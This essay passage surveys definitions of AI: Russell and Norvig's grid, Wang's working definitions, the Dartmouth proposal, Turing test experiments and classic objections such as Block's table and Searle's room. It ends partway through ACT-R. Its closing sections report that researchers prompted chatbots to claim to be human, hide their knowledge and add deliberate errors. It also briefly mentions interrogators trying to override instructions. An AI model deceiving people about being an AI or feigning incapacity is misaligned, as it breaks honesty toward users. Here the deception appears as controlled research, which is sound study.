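# Definitions of Artificial Intelligence: Imitating People, Reasoning Correctly and Acting Rationally

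## What does a definition of AI decide, and what are the main kinds?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field in which researchers try to build machines that can do things people associate with intelligence, such as playing games, proving theorems, holding a conversation or driving a car. The mathematician John McCarthy chose the name in 1955. Researchers have never agreed on a definition, and the ones they use set different tests for success. A machine passes some of these tests by resembling people, and others by reasoning correctly or taking the best available action, whether or not a person would do the same.

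Stockfish, a chess engine that plays far better than any human, shows how far the tests can diverge. Four questions about it seem natural: could it pass for a human player, does it think as human players do, are its inferences valid, and does it win?

Eisma, Koerts and de Winter (2024), in *Turing Tests in Chess*, had 24 chess players each play eight short games against hidden opponents and say after each game whether they had faced a person or a program. The experimenter entered every move after ten seconds so that speed would not give an engine away. Players called full-strength Stockfish an engine in 36 of its 48 games. They called the one real human a human in 34 of 48 games, and Maia a human in 33 of 48. Maia is a program that learned from records of human games to choose the moves people choose. Playing strength probably explains some of this difference. The human and Maia were both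 fairly weak, and the participants may have reasoned that any opponent that beat them easily was a machine.

As far as anyone can tell, the chess engine Stockfish does not think much like a human player. Engines of its type search many possible continuations and score the positions at the end, whereas strong human players rely heavily on recognising familiar patterns. Stockfish's inferences are partly valid. A search that follows every line to checkmate proves that a move wins, but most searches stop earlier, so their conclusions are only as good as the program's estimate of who stands better. Stockfish still wins, and *When machines take over* (Anicker, 2025) treats the superiority of machines at chess as settled and studies how it has affected the professional game.

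So the same program fails the first test and passes the last. A definition of AI sets the standard for success, using one of these questions or a mixture of them, and may leave open how the machine works inside.

### The four approaches

The four questions correspond to a grid that Russell and Norvig use to sort definitions in *Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook hundreds of universities have adopted. The grid is based on two distinctions. The first is whether a machine is judged by a human standard, which is how closely it resembles people, or by a rational standard, which is how closely it meets the ideal of doing the right thing given what it knows. The second is whether the standard applies to thought or behaviour.

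| | Human standard | Rational standard |
|---|---|---|
| Thought | Thinking humanly: does the program think as players do? | Thinking rationally: are its inferences valid? |
| Behaviour | Acting humanly: could it pass for a player? | Acting rationally: does it win? |

Russell and Norvig filled the boxes with definitions from eight earlier textbooks, published between 1978 and 1998. They illustrate acting humanly with Ray Kurzweil's 1990 description of AI as the art of making machines that perform "functions that require intelligence when performed by people", and thinking humanly with John Haugeland's 1985 phrase, "machines with minds, in the full and literal sense". They illustrate thinking rationally with Eugene Charniak and Drew McDermott's 1985 definition, "the study of mental faculties through the use of computational models", and acting rationally with the 1998 definition by David Poole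 and colleagues, the "study of the design of intelligent agents". An agent here is a system that receives observations from an environment and chooses actions. A rational agent chooses the action with the best outcome or, when outcomes are uncertain, the best expected outcome.

The definitions fit these categories only loosely, and Russell and Norvig say "roughly". Charniak and McDermott's wording contains no standard of correctness, so it could equally go under thinking humanly. Kurzweil's is an odder fit because it uses people only to pick out the tasks, and a machine that performed those tasks better than anyone alive would satisfy it. Stockfish satisfies it, although the players in the experiment mostly recognised it as a machine. "Acting humanly" therefore covers two separate achievements, doing what people do and being hard to tell apart from them.

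The two standards also call for different work. *What Is AI?*, the opening of the textbook's fourth edition, describes the human-centred approaches as partly an empirical science, which needs observations of how people actually behave and think, and the rational ones as a combination of mathematics and engineering. Researchers in the early decades often confused the two. They would conclude that an algorithm was a good model of human performance because it performed well, or that it performed well because it was a good model, though neither conclusion follows. Russell and Norvig build their whole book around rational agents, and they use the grid partly to explain that choice.

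### What the definition leaves open

David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook chapter *What is Artificial Intelligence?* judges intelligence by external behaviour alone, so an agent that behaves intelligently is intelligent. Russell and Norvig's preface is almost as permissive about how an agent works. It describes each agent as implementing a function from the observations it has received to the action it takes, and lists several quite different ways to implement that function, including sets of if-then rules, planning programs and neural networks. Definitions based on thought are stricter about the internal process. Its steps must resemble a person's if the goal is to think humanly, and must be valid if the goal is to reason correctly.

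Most AI systems now in the news contain neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, puts the number at millions if not trillions. Training adjusts these values a little at a time to improve the network's outputs on an objective. The objective is the quantity that the builders want the system to maximize or minimize, such as the number of games won or the number of wrong predictions. Training is one form of machine learning, the wider family of methods by which a program improves with experience. Some AI systems use no machine learning.

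Two kinds of training recur throughout the subject, and chess has an example of each. In imitation learning, builders train a system to reproduce recorded human behaviour. Maia's developers trained nine versions of it, one for each of nine skill levels, on 12 million human games each. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to obtain more reward, a number that measures how good its current situation is. AlphaZero, the program that Maia's developers adapted, learned by playing against itself. The two programs use similar networks, but Maia is trained to predict the likely human move and AlphaZero is trained to win, so Maia fits the human standard and AlphaZero fits the rational one.

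A large language model, the kind of system behind current chatbots, mixes the two. Its builders first train a neural network on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next, which amounts to imitating the people who wrote the text. They then usually train it further. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) describes such models as learning from both the statistics of language and reinforcement learning feedback. It is therefore not obvious which standard applies to a chatbot.

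A system is interpretable if its builders have designed it so that a person can follow how it reaches its output. A short list of if-then rules usually qualifies, but a large neural network usually does not, even though its builders can print out every parameter and operation. Nguyen explains that the limit is intelligibility, because researchers still have little understanding of how or why the network works despite having its full mathematical specification.

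### Working definitions and how to judge them

Arguments over what AI "really" means often mix up two kinds of definition. A dictionary definition records how people use a term. A working definition states what a researcher has decided to mean by the term, and so sets a goal for research. Wang, in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), considers the dictionary definition of AI easy to give: AI is whatever AI researchers have been doing. That is enough for a journal editor deciding whether a submission is in scope, but it doesn't help a researcher decide what to build.

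A working definition is a choice, so nobody can refute it by pointing to common usage, but it can still be a bad choice. Wang borrows four tests for judging a definition from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who drew them up in 1950 before trying to define probability.

The first is similarity to ordinary usage. A definition of intelligence has to apply to a normal human being, or it defines something else. People also talk meaningfully about animal and even extraterrestrial intelligence, so the definition should not depend on human peculiarities, but it should not be so wide that a program for sorting a list qualifies. The second is exactness. People should be able to use the definition to decide whether, or to what degree, a given thing is intelligent, and they cannot if it relies on words like "mind" or "thinking" that also need defining. The third is fruitfulness, which Wang thinks separates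 a working definition from a dictionary one. A builder should be able to work out from the definition which features of human intelligence to reproduce and which to ignore. The last is simplicity, which Wang values because a simple concept is easier to use.

We can try the tests on the definition Elaine Rich and Kevin Knight gave in 1991, that AI is the study of how to get computers to do whatever people, "at the moment", still do better. This is simple and close to the way people talk. It is exact enough on any given day, since one can check whether people or computers are better at a task. But the boundary moves whenever the field succeeds, so chess programs stopped counting as AI once they became better than the champions. Wang complains that definitions of this sort make AI whatever nobody has done yet. They also give a builder a list of targets but no idea of what they have in common.

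The tests conflict, as Wang admits, and each researcher weights them subjectively. Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, a reply to Wang, doubts that the field needs to settle on one definition. He wants a "big tent" where many working definitions coexist and some research proceeds without any, and he warns that people can use a narrow definition to exclude others' work. He also applies the exactness test to Wang's own definition of intelligence, as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, and finds that a reader needs two and a half more pages to learn what the words mean. Nguyen, by contrast, worries that without a clear notion of intelligence, each research programme judges its progress by its own standards and results do not accumulate across programmes.

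Stone seems right about the field as a whole. Wang's better argument is about a single project in which some design decisions follow one idea of AI and others follow an incompatible one. A broad definition of AI does not help such a project.

### Percepts, states and actions

Wang offers a notation that makes the differences between definitions easier to see. It describes any agent over a stretch of time by three sequences: the percepts it takes in (P), the internal states it passes through (S) and the actions it performs (A). H stands for a human and C for a computer. Wang distinguishes five kinds of definition, each requiring C to be like H in a different respect.

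| Kind of definition | What must match | In chess |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Pᶜ ≈ Pᴴ, Sᶜ ≈ Sᴴ, Aᶜ ≈ Aᴴ | Given similar games, the program goes through the same internal changes as a player's brain, and plays similar moves |
| Behaviour | Pᶜ ≈ Pᴴ, Aᶜ ≈ Aᴴ | Given similar games, the program plays like a person throughout |
| Capability | pᶜ ≈ pᴴ and aᶜ ≈ aᴴ at some pair of moments | The program finds the solution to a position that a person finds |
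| Function | fᶜ ≈ fᴴ, where a = f(p) | The program has a counterpart of some human faculty, such as planning |
| Principle | Fᶜ ≈ Fᴴ, where A = F(P) | One general rule links everything the agent has experienced to everything it does, in chess and elsewhere |

Lowercase letters stand for a single percept or action, and capitals for a whole history. Internal states appear only in the first row, so under the other four kinds of definition a builder can put anything inside the machine as long as it produces the right relation between inputs and outputs.

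These five kinds only partly match the four boxes of the grid. Behaviour corresponds to acting humanly, and Wang places theories of rational action under principle. But every line of the notation includes an H, because Wang regards every working definition as some abstraction from the human mind, whereas a rational standard in Russell and Norvig's sense does not need a human. Stone notes that this causes a problem for the capability definition, which seems to limit research to matching people and leave no place for superhuman play. Read literally, the formula would count Stockfish's best moves as failures, even though they are valuable precisely because a human would not have found them.

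The row a person adopts affects what they conclude about machines as well as what gets built. Wang considers whether machines could become more intelligent than people. If intelligence is a set of solvable problems, the set grows for machines and stays about the same size for humans, so machines will overtake us sooner or later. If it is a general principle, building an intelligent machine means that we have understood the principle. The machine may then apply it faster and more widely than we can, but Wang concludes that there is no higher intelligence beyond our comprehension. This second conclusion is open to doubt, since people can understand a rule without being able to follow the results of applying it a billion times. Still, people who disagree about whether machines could surpass us may agree on every fact about the machines.

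Wang does not think the five will converge. For instance, a perfect model of the brain would not automatically behave like a person, because behaviour also depends on a body and a lifetime of experience.

### The Dartmouth proposal

The disagreement over how to define AI is as old as the name. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky, Rochester and Shannon (1955) asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a two-month study by ten people at Dartmouth College in 1956. The study would proceed on the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely "that a machine can be made to simulate it". Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, treats this as the field's first forward-looking definition. Nguyen says that the proposal was meant to raise money and did not attempt to define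 intelligence. Nguyen's argument is stronger, since the conjecture is about what can be done with intelligence, not what it is.

Each of the four then wrote down what he himself wanted to do. Shannon planned to study mathematical models of brains together with the environments they adapt to, starting with very simple ones. Marvin Minsky described what is recognisably reinforcement learning, in which a machine is trained by trial and error against a criterion of success or failure, and builds a model of its surroundings so that it can try out actions internally first. McCarthy wanted an artificial language with some of the virtues of English, in which a computer could make conjectures and refer to itself. Rochester wanted machines to show originality. He thought he could either find out how the brain produces it and copy that, or take a class of problems that need originality and write a program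 that solves them by whatever means. He had spent most of his effort on the first approach and could not say which would be quicker.

Rochester's choice was already being debated. Cordeschi (2007), in *AI Turns Fifty*, traces the debate to a symposium in March 1955, where the computer scientist Anthony Oettinger distinguished building efficient machines as aids to human work from using computers to understand the brain. Herbert Simon, who attended the Dartmouth meeting, later made nearly the same distinction. He used "artificial intelligence" to mean imitating human processes only where that was the most efficient way to do the job, and he considered explaining the human mind by imitating it a separate use of computers.

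The summer did not bring the approaches together. In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), a short memoir, McCarthy recalls that most people came for brief, partly overlapping periods, that there was "no real joint work", and that those already working on AI mainly carried on as before. A mailing list attached to the proposal's typescript, apparently drawn up after the meeting, defines the problem as getting a machine to do things that we would call intelligent in a person. This is a loose human standard, since nobody has to mistake the machine for a person. By 1988 McCarthy had moved away from it. He wrote that AI concerned methods of achieving goals, and that the methods would be similar whether the problem solver was "human, a Martian, or a computer program".

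## What does it show if a machine can pass for a human?

Five years before McCarthy named the field, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* to test a machine by whether people could tell it apart from a human in conversation. He began with the question "Can machines think?" but refused to answer it from the ordinary use of the words, because then an opinion poll could settle the matter. He replaced the question with a game, now called the Turing test, which is the standard example of a test for acting humanly.

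### The imitation game

In Turing's game, an interrogator tries to work out which of two people is a man and which is a woman. The interrogator sits in a separate room, knows them only as X and Y, and exchanges typed messages with them so that their voices don't reveal their sex. The man tries to make the interrogator identify them wrongly, while the woman tries to help the interrogator and probably does best by telling the truth. Then a machine takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" as before.

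Turing's wording leaves some doubt about whom the machine should imitate. Some commentators think it has to impersonate a woman, as the man does in the man-woman game. Jack Copeland, in an introduction to Turing's paper, thinks this is unlikely, because Turing later has a man play the other part, and in 1952 Turing said that the machine has to pretend to be a man. On Copeland's reading, the man-woman game sets the pass mark. If interrogators are wrong in 40% of the games in which a man imitates a woman, a machine passes if they are wrong at least as often when it imitates a human.

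The figures that people associate with the test, five minutes and 70%, come from a forecast elsewhere in the paper. Turing believed that in about fifty years, or around 2000, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (some 125 megabytes) would play well enough that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. A machine could fulfil this forecast and still fall short of the man-woman benchmark, and the rules of the game contain no time limit. In 1952 Turing said that it would be at least 100 years before a machine passed, as Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026) note in *A Rigorous Turing Test*. The organisers of an event on the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death nevertheless treated the forecast as the criterion and announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed. Its developers had modelled it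 on a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which may have made the judges more forgiving of its English.

Turing treated passing the game as enough to show that a machine thinks, but he did not offer the game as a definition of thinking. He admitted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, and he called this objection "a very strong one". He replied only that nobody need worry about the objection if a machine does play well. Failing the game therefore does not show that a machine doesn't think. Anyone who defines AI as whatever can pass for human goes further than Turing did.

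Researchers have since changed most of the rules. In the two-party version, the interrogator talks to a single partner and says whether it is human. This is easier for the machine, because the interrogator has no real person to compare it with, and because an interrogator who calls everyone human gives it a perfect score. About 1.5 million people played *Human or Not?*, an online game of this kind with two-minute chats, and when their partner was a program, they identified it correctly 60% of the time. In the total Turing test, the machine also has a robot body and must deal with objects and people. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest from 1991 to 2019, offered a silver medal for fooling half the judges in the three-party game, but no program won the medal. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* mentions that CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep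 programs out, reverse the roles by making a machine the interrogator.

### ELIZA and the language models

The first program to make people wonder whether a machine could pass for a human was ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* explains how it works. The program looks for keywords in what the user types and ranks them, so that "father" takes priority over "everybody". If a user types that their father is afraid of everybody, it asks what else comes to mind when they think of their father. It swaps "you" and "I" to turn a remark into a question. It also stores sentences containing "my" and brings one back later if it finds no keyword. If all else fails, it uses a stock reply. Although the program has no model of what a father is, Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in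 private.

ELIZA was the control in the experiments that produced the first strong evidence of machines passing for human. Jones and Bergen, in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026; preprint 2025), recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human competing with the machine. The interrogator chatted with a person and a machine side by side on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which was human.

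Jones and Bergen gave the language models one of two prompts, or sets of instructions, before the conversation started. In the basic prompt, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. They also gave it the rules and some recent news. In the persona prompt, they added instructions to behave like a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human.

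| System | All games | Undergraduates | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 21% | 17% | 25% |

A machine that nobody can distinguish from a person should score about 50%, but interrogators who paid no attention would produce the same score. ELIZA's low score rules out inattention, since the interrogators could evidently spot a weak program. The undergraduates' result for LLaMa with a persona is fairly weak evidence, because 108 games are too few to tell a true rate of 50% from one of 40%. The result for GPT-4.5 with a persona is clearer, since interrogators in both groups chose it significantly more often than they chose the real person.

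The persona made most of the difference. With the basic prompt, neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o did significantly better than a sixty-year-old program that matches keywords. Jones and Bergen had also chosen their two main models and the persona after trying seven models and five prompts, so the top rows show the best combination they found. They reply, correctly, that every AI system needs some instructions, but in this case the researchers supplied the knowledge of what a convincing human sounds like. Bergen makes a similar point in UC San Diego's press release *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, saying that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how.

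These numbers also show why Turing's forecast is a poor pass mark. An interrogator who is right 70% of the time mistakes the machine for the human 30% of the time. Both language models exceeded 30% overall with the basic prompt, and ELIZA came within three percentage points of it on Prolific.

Because five minutes is a short time to question two people at once, Jones and Bergen ran a further experiment in which 205 Prolific participants had to keep talking for a full 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5, again with the persona. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. LLaMa's rate on Prolific had been 65% in the shorter games. The extra ten minutes may have helped the interrogators a little, but a drop of that size could easily be chance.

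### What the interrogators were judging

Turing imagined interrogators asking for sonnets, sums and chess moves. Interrogators in San Diego mostly made small talk, in 61% of games, or asked about opinions, feelings and experiences, in half of them. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. When explaining their verdicts, people usually cited style, such as a typing error or a conversation that flowed well, and some said they could just tell. Several people chose ELIZA as the human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI.

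Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness more than intelligence, and measures humanlikeness only indirectly. Interrogators compare each partner's behaviour with their ideas of how people and machines behave. GPT-4.5 could therefore be judged human more often than real people, because it matched those expectations better than the average participant, who was simply being themselves. Perhaps the humans would have done equally well if someone had also told them to play an introverted 19-year-old. Because the test depends on interrogators' expectations, its results can go out of date as people learn what chatbots sound like, even if the chatbots stay the same.

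The result shows that a program can keep up an open-ended conversation with a stranger who is looking for faults, while competing against a real person. No program before language models could do that reliably. For this reason, Jones and Bergen value the test as a complement to fixed sets of questions, which a model may have memorised. But the interrogators set few hard problems, so the experiments provide little evidence about how well the models could solve them.

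### A failure under different rules

Temtsin and colleagues object that nobody who reported a pass had followed Turing's instructions. They ran the computer game and the man-woman game 37 times each, in person, at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. The interrogator sat in one room and the other players in another. Each of the 185 participants played once, with no time limit. At the end, the interrogator labelled the two laptops "computer" and "human" in one game, and "man" and "woman" in the other.

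Interrogators were wrong about the machine, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, in only one of 37 games, but they were wrong in 21 of the 37 games in which a man imitated a woman. The median length was about 12 minutes for games with the machine and about 24 minutes for games with a man imitating a woman.

Temtsin and colleagues conclude that claims that a machine has passed are premature, and suggest that short time limits may explain the earlier results. Their own data give that explanation little support. The length of a game had no significant effect on whether the interrogator was right, and interrogators answered correctly in all of the few games that ended within five minutes. The 15-minute games in San Diego are also evidence against the explanation, although they reasonably point out that a fixed 15 minutes is still a limit.

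The choice of model is a more likely explanation. GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023 and is older than every language model that passed in San Diego. Its close relative GPT-4o, with only the basic prompt, convinced about one interrogator in five there that it was human. The prompts also differed. The Canterbury prompt told the model to pose as a student but to answer "in formal language for up to two sentences", which is unusual for a student in a chat, while the San Diego persona used slang. Because the model, prompt, setting and time limit all changed together, it is impossible to tell which of them mattered. GPT-4.5 might have failed in the Canterbury laboratory, and GPT-4-Turbo might have done much better with slang. Running one model with one prompt under both sets of rules would separate the effect of the rules from that of the model and prompt.

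The Canterbury experiment helps with the dispute over the pass mark. Interrogators correctly identified the man and the woman in 43% of games, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Turing's benchmark was therefore roughly the same as the 50% mark that other researchers use, at least for these participants, so the pass in San Diego probably did not depend on using the simpler mark.

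### Imitating one particular person

In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested whether an impersonator can pass for a particular person, which one would expect to be harder than passing for just any human. In their *Personal Imitation Game*, the interrogator knows the person and has to tell them from an impersonator. Ten groups of three friends first played it among themselves. They discussed a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, for up to ten minutes. The rules barred questions like what someone had given for a birthday. Interrogators identified their friend in 17 of 30 rounds, hardly better than guessing.

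The researchers then built a system around Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to imitate the paper's lead author. It could search 434,085 messages from his conversations between 2013 and 2024, and its prompt contained his scores on a personality test, a description of his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. Twenty of his friends and colleagues acted as interrogators. When the system competed with a friend who was also imitating him, the interrogators chose the system in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed with the lead author, they chose him in 13 of 20.

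Wellyanto and colleagues say that, with so few rounds, both results are compatible with random guessing. The rounds among friends also make the second result hard to interpret. If friends can barely recognise each other in a short text chat about an elephant, a machine can pass for one of them without copying much about that person.

### Could something unintelligent pass?

Block thinks that human judges are too easy to fool, and he gives ELIZA as his example. But his main argument would apply even if the judges were perfect. He imagines a machine that stores every conversation that could take place in an hour and in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. There are finitely many of these, because people type at a limited speed. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one and prints the next line. When the interrogator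 answers, it searches for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on until the hour is up. The machine would talk as sensibly as any person, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, two of the organisers of the Dartmouth summer, had raised the same objection in 1956.

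A machine that stored a reply to every possible message could not exist. On a keyboard with 100 symbols, there are about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible opening messages of 500 characters, while the observable universe contains perhaps 10⁸⁰ atoms. Copeland argues that this answers the objection to Turing's criterion, which Turing needed to hold only in the actual world. The reply works for a criterion, but it doesn't help someone who wants to define intelligence as passing the test, since a definition should also give the right answer for machines that nobody can build.

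McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, questions whether a lookup table that passed the test would be unintelligent. If researchers had a program that worked like a human mind, they could automatically convert it into a table by recording its response to every possible input. The table would be a faster version of the original, much as programmers store results to avoid recalculating them, and anyone who thinks the original program can think would have to explain why the table can't. McDermott also points out that the argument needs a fixed time limit, because otherwise a finite table eventually runs out. Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, objects to the argument for a different reason, claiming that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

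Block seems right that people care how a machine produces its answers, and McDermott seems right that Block's table is a poor guide to which methods are wrong. We can learn little about language models from either argument, because a model with hundreds of billions of parameters is tiny compared with the table. It cannot store a reply for every possible conversation, so it has to construct most of what it says.

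The philosopher John Searle's Chinese room argument of 1980 is broader, because it is meant to apply to every program. Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in Chinese writing, and he uses the rules to work out which symbols to pass back. The rules are so good that the people outside believe they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker. The man is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands none of the Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program, whatever the program is, cannot be enough for understanding.

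The best-known answer, the systems reply, is that the man is only one component, and the whole system of man, rules and paper may understand Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and throw away the paper, and he would still not understand Chinese. Defenders say this assumes what it should prove, since a system running in the man's head might understand things that he does not. The scale of the calculation also makes the scene hard to imagine. A person working through LLaMa-3.1-405B by hand, at one arithmetic operation a second, would need about 25,000 years for each word. This slowness is a reason to distrust quick intuitions about what such a process could or couldn't do, although it does not create understanding.

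Turing had already answered a version of this objection. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said in 1949 that no machine equals a brain until it writes a sonnet because of emotions it has felt. Turing replied that if the only way to know that a machine thinks is to be the machine, then the only way to know that another person thinks is to be that person. He said people avoid this problem through a "polite convention that everyone thinks". Harnad (1991), in *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, likewise holds that in practice everyone uses some form of Turing test on everyone else. This is a fair point, but people also know that others have bodies and brains like their own, which is a reason to extend the convention to them that doesn't apply to a machine.

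Someone who defines AI purely as acting humanly can accept Searle's whole Chinese room argument. The man in the room does produce the behaviour. Searle disputes the inference from passing the test to having a mind, which a builder who wants only the behaviour does not need to make.

### Could something intelligent fail?

The cognitive scientist Robert French argued in 1990 that the test would exclude intelligent machines that had not lived in the world as people do. He proposed questions that draw on associations people pick up without noticing, such as how good "Flugly" would be as the name of a child's teddy bear, or of a glamorous film star. An interrogator could ask a sample of people beforehand and compare their average ratings with the answers in the game. French thought that only a machine with humanlike experience of the world could get these right. He compared the test to one for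 flight, devised on an island where seagulls are the only things that fly. If the islanders define flight as being indistinguishable from a seagull on radar, they will reject aeroplanes, bats and most other birds.

French's prediction about machines has not held up well. In 2001 Peter Turney answered a sample of French's questions with a program that used statistics from about 350 million web pages and had no body or life history. In the San Diego study, questions about human experience were among the least effective. Jones and Bergen suggest this is because the models' training text contains many descriptions of experiences such as being in love. Interrogators who typed nonsense or tried to override the model's instructions were right more often, though possibly because better interrogators used these tactics. A machine can still fail the test merely because it differs from humans. This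 point, which French made with his seagull example, does not depend on how well machines do.

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford urged the field to stop treating the test as its goal. They complained that it rewards skill at deceiving a judge, and that a researcher whose program fails learns little about what to improve. The second complaint is weaker now that experimenters measure win rates. In San Diego these ranged from 21% to 73% and showed clearly that the persona helped. The first complaint still stands, because the persona made the program better at deceiving judges.

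Russell and Norvig make the same case by comparing AI with flight. Engineers learned to build flying machines after they stopped imitating birds and began to study aerodynamics, and aeronautics textbooks do not define the field's goal as building machines that can fool pigeons. They add that AI researchers have put little effort into passing the Turing test. The comparison is good advice for builders who already know what counts as success. Anyone can see whether an aeroplane stays up, but there is no equally obvious sign that a machine is intelligent, which is why Turing compared machines with people. Critics of the test therefore need to offer another standard, and Russell and Norvig propose rational action.

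### What builders have to produce

Turing saw early on that a machine playing his game would have to hide some of its abilities. In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. After about 30 seconds, the reply is 105621, which is too low by 100. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but later in the paper he says the machine would "deliberately introduce mistakes" because perfect arithmetic would expose it.

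The recent experimenters all built faults of this kind into their systems. Jones and Bergen delayed each message according to its length. Wellyanto and colleagues had their system wait at least ten seconds and then type at 40 words a minute. The Canterbury team prompted GPT-4-Turbo to make frequent grammatical errors and omit punctuation. According to Temtsin and colleagues, the experimenters in an earlier two-party test told the model to be bad at maths and to admit that it did not know much. In San Diego, interrogators who judged a partner to be human because it did not know something were among those most often right, which suggests that the models still showed too much knowledge.

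The machine also has to lie about what it is, or at least let people believe something false. Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models" in UC San Diego's press release, and unless instructed otherwise, a language model fails at once by admitting that it is an AI. The prompt for the *Personal Imitation Game* never mentioned deception or an opponent and only asked the model to write as a certain man would, but the effect on his friends was the same. At Canterbury, Temtsin and colleagues chose their contestant by asking several commercial chatbots, already set up to play the game, "Are you a bot?" and disqualifying any that said yes.

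## What would it take for a machine to think the way people do?

The delays and grammatical errors that experimenters gave their chatbots in Turing tests only made them seem human. For example, a program that waits before sending a long message appears to be typing slowly. If AI means thinking the way people do, a machine's delays and errors have to arise for the same reasons as a person's.

A child who works out 52 − 27 as 35 has probably taken the smaller digit from the larger in each column, whichever was on top. A program that subtracts correctly and then adds random errors could match the child's score over a whole test, but it would rarely write 35 here. Similarly, if people take longer over problems that require borrowing and a program doesn't, the program is probably using a different method.

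The strictest definition in Wang's notation requires a machine to go through the same internal changes as a brain. Most researchers who build models of thought require only the same steps in the same order, on any hardware. They can't observe the steps of human thought directly. Each additional measure rules out some possible procedures, but two different procedures may still produce the same answers, response times and errors.

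### The General Problem Solver

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon were the first to turn this idea into a working method. With the programmer Cliff Shaw, they proposed that a program could be a psychological theory. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958), the three argued that simple processes, suitably organised, are enough to solve problems. But they could not yet compare their program with people in detail, because the experimental subjects had worked on somewhat different problems.

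Newell and Simon made that comparison with their next program, the General Problem Solver (GPS). They gave a student a logic problem and a list of rules for rewriting expressions, and recorded what the student said while working. The student had to talk during the task because people who explain themselves afterwards may invent a tidier account. Newell and Simon then ran GPS on the same problem and compared its trace, a printed record of its steps, with the transcript.

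GPS compares the current state with the goal, picks out a difference and looks for a rule that reduces it. If the rule can't be applied yet, GPS makes applying it a new, smaller goal. Newell and Simon called this means-ends analysis. The table shows how GPS turns "R and (if not P, then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R".

| Current expression | Difference from the goal | Rule applied |
|---|---|---|
| R and (if not P, then Q) | R is on the wrong side | Swap the two sides of "and" |
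| (if not P, then Q) and R | "If … then" where the goal has "or" | Rewrite "if not P, then Q" as "P or Q" |
| (P or Q) and R | P and Q are in the wrong order | Swap the two sides of "or" |
| (Q or P) and R | None | Stop |

On a harder problem of this type, the student's transcript followed GPS's trace closely for a while. The student rewrote both halves of an expression, noticed that one letter now had the wrong sign, and decided that it would have been better to rewrite only the left half. GPS chose the same rule to fix the sign but applied it to the current expression, whereas the student went back and corrected the earlier step. Newell and Simon acknowledged that nothing in the program corresponded to going back in this way. They considered this a specific fault in their theory, though it would not matter to someone who only wanted the problem solved.

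The method is limited because people don't say everything they think, and a match with one student's transcript is weak evidence about people in general. Even so, Anderson (1993) wrote that Newell and Simon's basic conception of problem solving still framed research more than twenty years after their 1972 book.

### ACT-R and Soar

GPS covered one kind of thinking. A cognitive architecture is a more ambitious program that specifies the parts of the mind that stay the same from task to task, such as how memory works. The modeller adds only the knowledge needed for each task.

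ACT-R, which John Anderson and colleagues developed, stores facts in one memory and production rules in another. A production rule pairs a condition with an action, such as "if the goal is to add two digits and the sum is unknown, look up the sum." In each cycle, ACT-R checks which rules fit the current goal, what the system is looking at and what it has just retrieved from memory. If several fit, it chooses the one that has proved most useful, with some randomness. It then carries out that rule, which changes the situation for the next cycle. Only one rule can act at a time, and each normally takes 50 milliseconds, so a procedure with two more rules should take a person about a tenth of a second longer.

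Looking up a fact takes a variable amount of time, which depends on the fact's activation. Leaving out context and random noise, activation A and retrieval time T are

A = ln(t₁⁻ᵈ + t₂⁻ᵈ + …) and T = F·e⁻ᴬ

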